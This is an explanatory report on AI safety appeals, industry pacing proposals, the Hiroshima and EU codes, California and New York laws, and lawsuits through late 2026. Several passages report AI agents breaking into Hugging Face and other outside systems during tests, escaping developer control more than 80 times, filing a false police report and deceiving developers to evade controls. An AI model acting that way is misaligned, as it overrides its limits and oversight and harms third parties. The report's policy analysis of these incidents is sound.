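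Neither poll can show whether the letter changed anyone's mind, because neither asked the same question before the letter appeared. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans over a longer period whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who chose "more concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Both 2023 appeals fell within that period, but so did most of the public's first experience of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. The share was still about half in June 2025.

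The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults to accompany the October 2025 statement. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The fieldwork ended more than two weeks before the statement came out, so the poll measured existing support rather than the campaign's effect.

Researchers' estimates of the danger barely changed. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 5%. A larger survey in autumn 2023, after both appeals, found the same median. The letters may have made researchers more willing to discuss a risk they already believed in, as the Center for AI Safety had hoped, but these surveys did not measure that.

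### Did governments respond?

Tegmark told the Guardian that the March letter had more political impact than he had expected, and pointed to hearings in Congress and Britain's upcoming summit at Bletchley Park. Both came after the letter, but governments had other reasons to act. ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and Hinton had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

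The clearest evidence of influence comes from politicians who referred to the appeals. On 17 April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a letter. They agreed with the institute that powerful AI needed political attention, rejected some of its more alarming language, and asked for a global summit. Senators asked witnesses about the proposed pause at the hearing in May. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the one-sentence statement in her annual address that September.

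It is harder to credit the May statement with bringing about the British summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed "existential threats" with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and announced the summit two weeks after that meeting. The statement may have strengthened his case, but he was already taking the subject seriously.

No government imposed the moratorium that the March letter requested. The October 2025 statement had even less visible effect at first. Seven weeks after it came out, President Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI.

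### Company leaders call for a slower pace

In July 2026 the calls began to come from inside the industry. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

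Later that month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. This was less than the request to slow down described in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), since someone could sign without believing that the time to use those tools had come. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

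Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He still thought the 2023 proposal had "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. His account therefore does not support the idea that the March 2023 letter led to his 2026 proposal.

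He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

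Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which verifies a slowdown but doesn't require one. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His outline of the plan does not specify a maximum rate of progress or a way to measure it.

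Other executives agreed quickly. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman told staff OpenAI was considering slowing down. Hassabis called the direction "correct" but thought the details needed work, according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days before the essay.

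### From calls to action

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the models' weights and improve their alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied. Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

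This is the most direct evidence of a company head signing a public appeal and then slowing the company's training. It does not show that the appeal caused the delay, since Amodei both signed the July statement and decided Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's halts earlier in the year followed security incidents, but Amodei said no incident prompted this delay.

Six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause requested in the 2023 letter. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November, though its embedded evaluators might be able to. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

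Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model in research on improving later models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of that research for 56 days a year, and staff could use the previous model in the meantime. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so each model would become available for the research just as its successor arrived. A company could shorten the total by deciding that some models did not advance the frontier.

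Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks Congress for this speed limit along with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and rules on the pace of frontier development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but does not say what evidence would persuade it.

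OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew.

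*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a company would still have to work out which score indicates that a model is too capable for people to control. Downes's judgement is too harsh if an independent body sets the thresholds and can reject inadequate safeguards. If OpenAI makes those decisions itself, the proposal adds little to its existing safety framework.

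Agreeing with a call commits a developer to little, as Google DeepMind's conduct shows. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's second essay, the company credited AI's ability to improve itself, the process Amodei wants to slow down, for a leap in Gemini's performance.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a much stricter proposal, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

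The bill would ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

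The October 2025 statement also proposed a ban on superintelligence, but its ban could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the bill's ban as permanent. The bill's definition is also broader, since it requires ability at "a broad range" of tasks rather than essentially all of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects to this breadth in its title. The shared goal does not show that the statement produced the bill, which came 11 months later and only two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

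Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Reason reports that Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

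### The critics and the replies

Many critics thought the 2023 appeals exaggerated what AI could do. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the risks of language models, accused the March letter's organisers of spreading hype. They wanted people to focus on existing harms, such as worker exploitation and the use of people's data without permission. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023).

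Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in the center's press release that governments and companies should deal with immediate risks such as misinformation and also prepare for later ones, because few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19. Some experimental evidence suggests that concern about one kind of risk does not reduce concern about the other. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not test whether politicians have time to address both.

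The charge of hype has become harder to defend since AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026. Amodei's objection that the call for a pause came too early to be useful remains plausible, but it conflicts with the July 2026 statement he signed, which warned that the tools for slowing down did not yet exist. Campaigners could reply that governments should have started building those tools in 2023.

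Critics also complained that established companies benefit from fear of AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, argued in October 2023 that large companies were promoting the idea that AI could cause human extinction to obtain rules that would hurt open-source competitors. This criticism fits the May statement, which leading developers signed, better than the March letter, whose proposed pause would have stopped them while smaller companies caught up.

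Critics raised this suspicion again in 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Some coordination between competitors might also break antitrust law, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Amodei's first essay lends the critics some support, because it recommends coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

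In his second essay, Amodei argues that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is a partial answer to the suspicion of sheltering behind weak federal rules, since a company that only wanted to do that would be unlikely to ask for either policy. Mowshowitz worries instead that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages others to do the same, and that even its safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

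Ng also objected in March 2023 that a moratorium was unrealistic unless governments enforced it. The organisers stressed in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were asking only a very small group of developers to stop one kind of training. Two weeks later they published policy recommendations that included outside audits and control of access to large amounts of computing power.

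Their answer is reasonable for the largest training runs, which need data centres too big to hide easily. It works less well for Amodei's waiting period, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether a model is serving customers or helping to design its successor. Embedded evaluators could tell which it was doing if the company gave them full access. Amodei acknowledges that verification would be a serious challenge in an agreement with authoritarian governments, which would have to let similar inspectors into their laboratories.

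## Codes of practice with and without a law behind them

Many of the people who called for a slowdown also wanted governments to set rules for AI developers, and some governments already had. The G7's Hiroshima code, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, and laws in California and New York set out similar steps for developers: assess severe risks, reduce them, and report on both. Nobody can punish a developer for ignoring the Hiroshima code, but the European Commission can fine one up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the law behind the EU code.

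### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023 under Japan's presidency. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards and protecting model weights. Governments wrote the code and invited developers to follow it, so it has no signatories.

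In February 2025 the OECD launched a scheme for organisations to report on how they follow the code, and published the first reports that April. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, counts 19 companies in the April batch, while the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports in the first round. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to take part, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

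The reports cover how each organisation identifies and manages risks, who is responsible for this, how it marks AI-generated content and what safety research it does. The OECD analysed 20 of them and found that the organisations worried about diverse risks and identified them in equally diverse ways. This makes the reports hard to compare. One company could answer the question about risks by describing tests of whether its AI system would help with biological weapons, and another could answer it by describing checks for bias in a hiring tool.

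Nobody checks whether the answers are true, and CADE notes that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. The scheme therefore resembles Responsible Care in the 1990s, when chemical companies assessed themselves.

The OECD sees a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency" in the reports, but twenty-five reports from around the world are thin evidence for that, especially as the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in the same year. Brookings argues more modestly that companies can learn from each other's reports and that business customers can use them to compare suppliers. Participants also told the Japanese government that reporting had benefited them internally. This is plausible, since someone has to find out what each department does before writing it down, but the claim comes from organisations that had chosen to report.

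The second version of the scheme invites reports from organisations that deploy or supply AI as well as those that develop it. This will probably increase the number of reports without revealing much more about frontier developers.

### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act describes these duties only briefly, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The European Commission published the code in July 2025.

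The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter calls for companies to document each model for regulators and for businesses that build on it. The copyright chapter calls for a policy on obeying EU copyright law, including respecting website owners' signals that they do not want their content copied. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It calls for companies to write a safety framework, test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents.

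Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not follow the code has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asks two companies, only one of which signed the code, how they assess the risk of cyberattacks. The signatory can show that it followed the relevant part of the code, while the other company must first persuade the office that its own method satisfies the Act.

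Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign and kept operating in Europe, so the US government overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Still, the code is clearly less voluntary than the Hiroshima one.

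### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 signatories at the start of August 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission's list had shrunk to 21, and small firms such as Accexible were no longer on it. The list included eight companies that had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, another Seoul signatory, signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. The other 11 Seoul signatories are not on the list.

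Meta announced its refusal two weeks before the duties took effect. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back AI development in Europe. The complaint that the code went beyond the Act has some basis. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models, for example, but it does not say that outsiders must take part. Refusing to sign did not remove any of Meta's legal duties. Meta was free to meet them in another way and explain how, but it gave up the code as a convenient defence.

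xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the code's copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Its choice is a little surprising, because xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety framework that May. Perhaps it expected the safety chapter to cost less than the copyright chapter, which affects the data it can use for training.

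Major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### The Commission's first cases

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access models and order a company to recall one (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

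The AI Office first used these powers after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Its first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

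On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered the incidents, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

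The lawyers' reading follows the usual logic of product law, which regulates what companies put on the market. But it would leave a large gap, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory can do as much damage as one already released. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the code's safety chapter, which asks companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, so they may have promised more than the Act requires. If the Commission cannot fine them under the Act for what happens before release, that part of the code is an ordinary voluntary commitment.

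### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have created a state agency to oversee frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on better evidence. The next year he signed SB 53, a milder law that took effect on 1 January 2026.

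SB 53 applies mainly to developers that build very large models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's emergency office an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must also report serious safety incidents and protect staff who raise concerns. Metaverse Law puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

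Most importantly, a company can now break the law by violating its own framework. The company still decides most of what it commits to in the framework, and it can weaken those commitments if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) summed up the duty as following a plan of your choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

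The Midas Project, which had tracked xAI's missed deadline, soon accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had rated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not applied. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. A court could now have to decide what the framework means, whereas before 2026 the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation.

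New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

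| | Who must follow it | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| EU code and AI Act | All providers must obey the Act, and signatories agree to follow the code | AI Office, since August 2026 | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New York's new office and attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

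For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 600 times the Californian fine for one violation. The state laws probably depend more on bad publicity and on documents that come out in court than on fines.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older kinds of law rather than SB 53: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community.

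SB 53 may have been a poor fit. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws forbid.

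Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's promises. He alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control while removing safeguards, ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and breaking its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

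Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order would probably matter more than the penalties in either case.

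Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same statute. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. If either suit succeeds, a company's public promises about safety could have legal consequences even where no AI law requires them.

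### Did the laws lead companies to publish frameworks?

Legal duties were probably not the main reason companies wrote safety frameworks. If they had been, most frameworks from the 20 companies that signed in Seoul should have appeared shortly before a legal deadline, but the dates do not follow that pattern.

| Period | Legal duty in the EU or California | What the Seoul signatories published |
|---|---|---|
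| September 2023 to July 2025 | None | First frameworks from 12 companies, including xAI's draft |
| August to December 2025 | The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks | xAI's final version, and a separate Anthropic framework for California's law |
| January to June 2026 | The EU duty, plus California's duty to publish a framework | Fuller versions from several leading developers |

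All 12 companies published their first framework before either law required one, and several did so in the days before the Paris summit. A voluntary deadline therefore explains the timing better than a legal one. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates also published frameworks, although European and American rules probably mattered less to them.

The laws seem to have influenced later versions of the frameworks more than the first ones. xAI published its final framework 18 days after the EU duties began. Anthropic published its framework for California about two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Both companies already had a document, and the laws gave them a reason to produce a more complete one.

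Mistral is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that law drives adoption. It is based in France and signed the whole EU code, yet it failed the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in the summer of 2026. xAI, which had signed the code's safety chapter and was also subject to Californian law, failed too. But the index relies largely on public evidence, and Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that it has not published. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Mistral's grade shows that a legal duty did not make the company transparent, but it isn't evidence about the effect of enforcement.

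The AI Office itself expected some delay. Its FAQ acknowledges that signatories might need time to carry out measures such as those on cybersecurity.

### Does legal risk make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework says it will delay any model that breaks into a test network in more than 1% of attempts, and another's says it will "consider appropriate measures". If both release a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, California could fine the first developer but would struggle to fine the second, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first to adopt the vaguer wording.

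Some of the evidence fits this worry. Fifty-four days after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause unilaterally. It also keeps its Californian compliance framework separate from its broader safety policy, and describes the broader policy as voluntary. This separation may limit how many promises California can enforce, although a misleading statement in either document could still have legal consequences for the company.

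But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and that explains the retreat at least as well as legal risk does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had softened their promises in early 2025, months before California passed SB 53. Anthropic also took on new disclosure duties in the same revision, despite the law. Legal risk may have affected the wording without being the main cause of the retreat.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements, so that a company gains less by being vague. SB 53 does this only in part, because it lists subjects that a framework must cover, such as thresholds and cybersecurity, but lets each developer choose the thresholds. The EU code is more detailed, which is one reason Meta objected to it.

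Companies also want the rules in different places to match. In a letter to Newsom in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate regimes such as the EU code, which it had just said it would sign. One strong set of rules would be cheaper to follow than several and easier for outsiders to check, but governments might settle on the weakest version.

### A standards body for frontier AI

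In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would examine frontier models before release and combine industry expertise with legal authority. The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or ban them.

Federal law gives FINRA this power and requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Members' fees fund FINRA, which helps it afford specialist staff.

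An AI body would need similar support from Congress. If membership were optional, a developer that disliked a decision could leave, or never join. The nuclear operators' institute kept its members partly because their insurer required them to belong, but no insurer has that power over AI developers. The body would also need the authority to see unreleased models and test records and to delay a release. A law could address the antitrust problem as well, since companies that delay products on the orders of a supervised regulator are not making a private agreement with their rivals.

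The government would probably have to keep final authority over a private body's decisions. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body was unlikely to be entitled to that much power on its own. An order to hold back a model worth billions of dollars would raise the same objection. Congress would have to choose an agency to hear appeals, and that agency would need enough experts to understand them.

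The job would also be harder in AI than in stockbroking. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and mostly checks them against settled rules, such as capital requirements. An AI body would have perhaps half a dozen important members, who would fund it and employ many of the people qualified to work for it. Its staff would have to judge whether a new model was dangerous, using tests that researchers still disagree about. It would have no authority over Chinese developers, except perhaps over what they sold in the United States.

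Congress has not created such a body. A broad AI bill backed by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed by mid-November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). The companies could set up a voluntary version in the meantime, but it could not stop a member determined to go ahead with a release.
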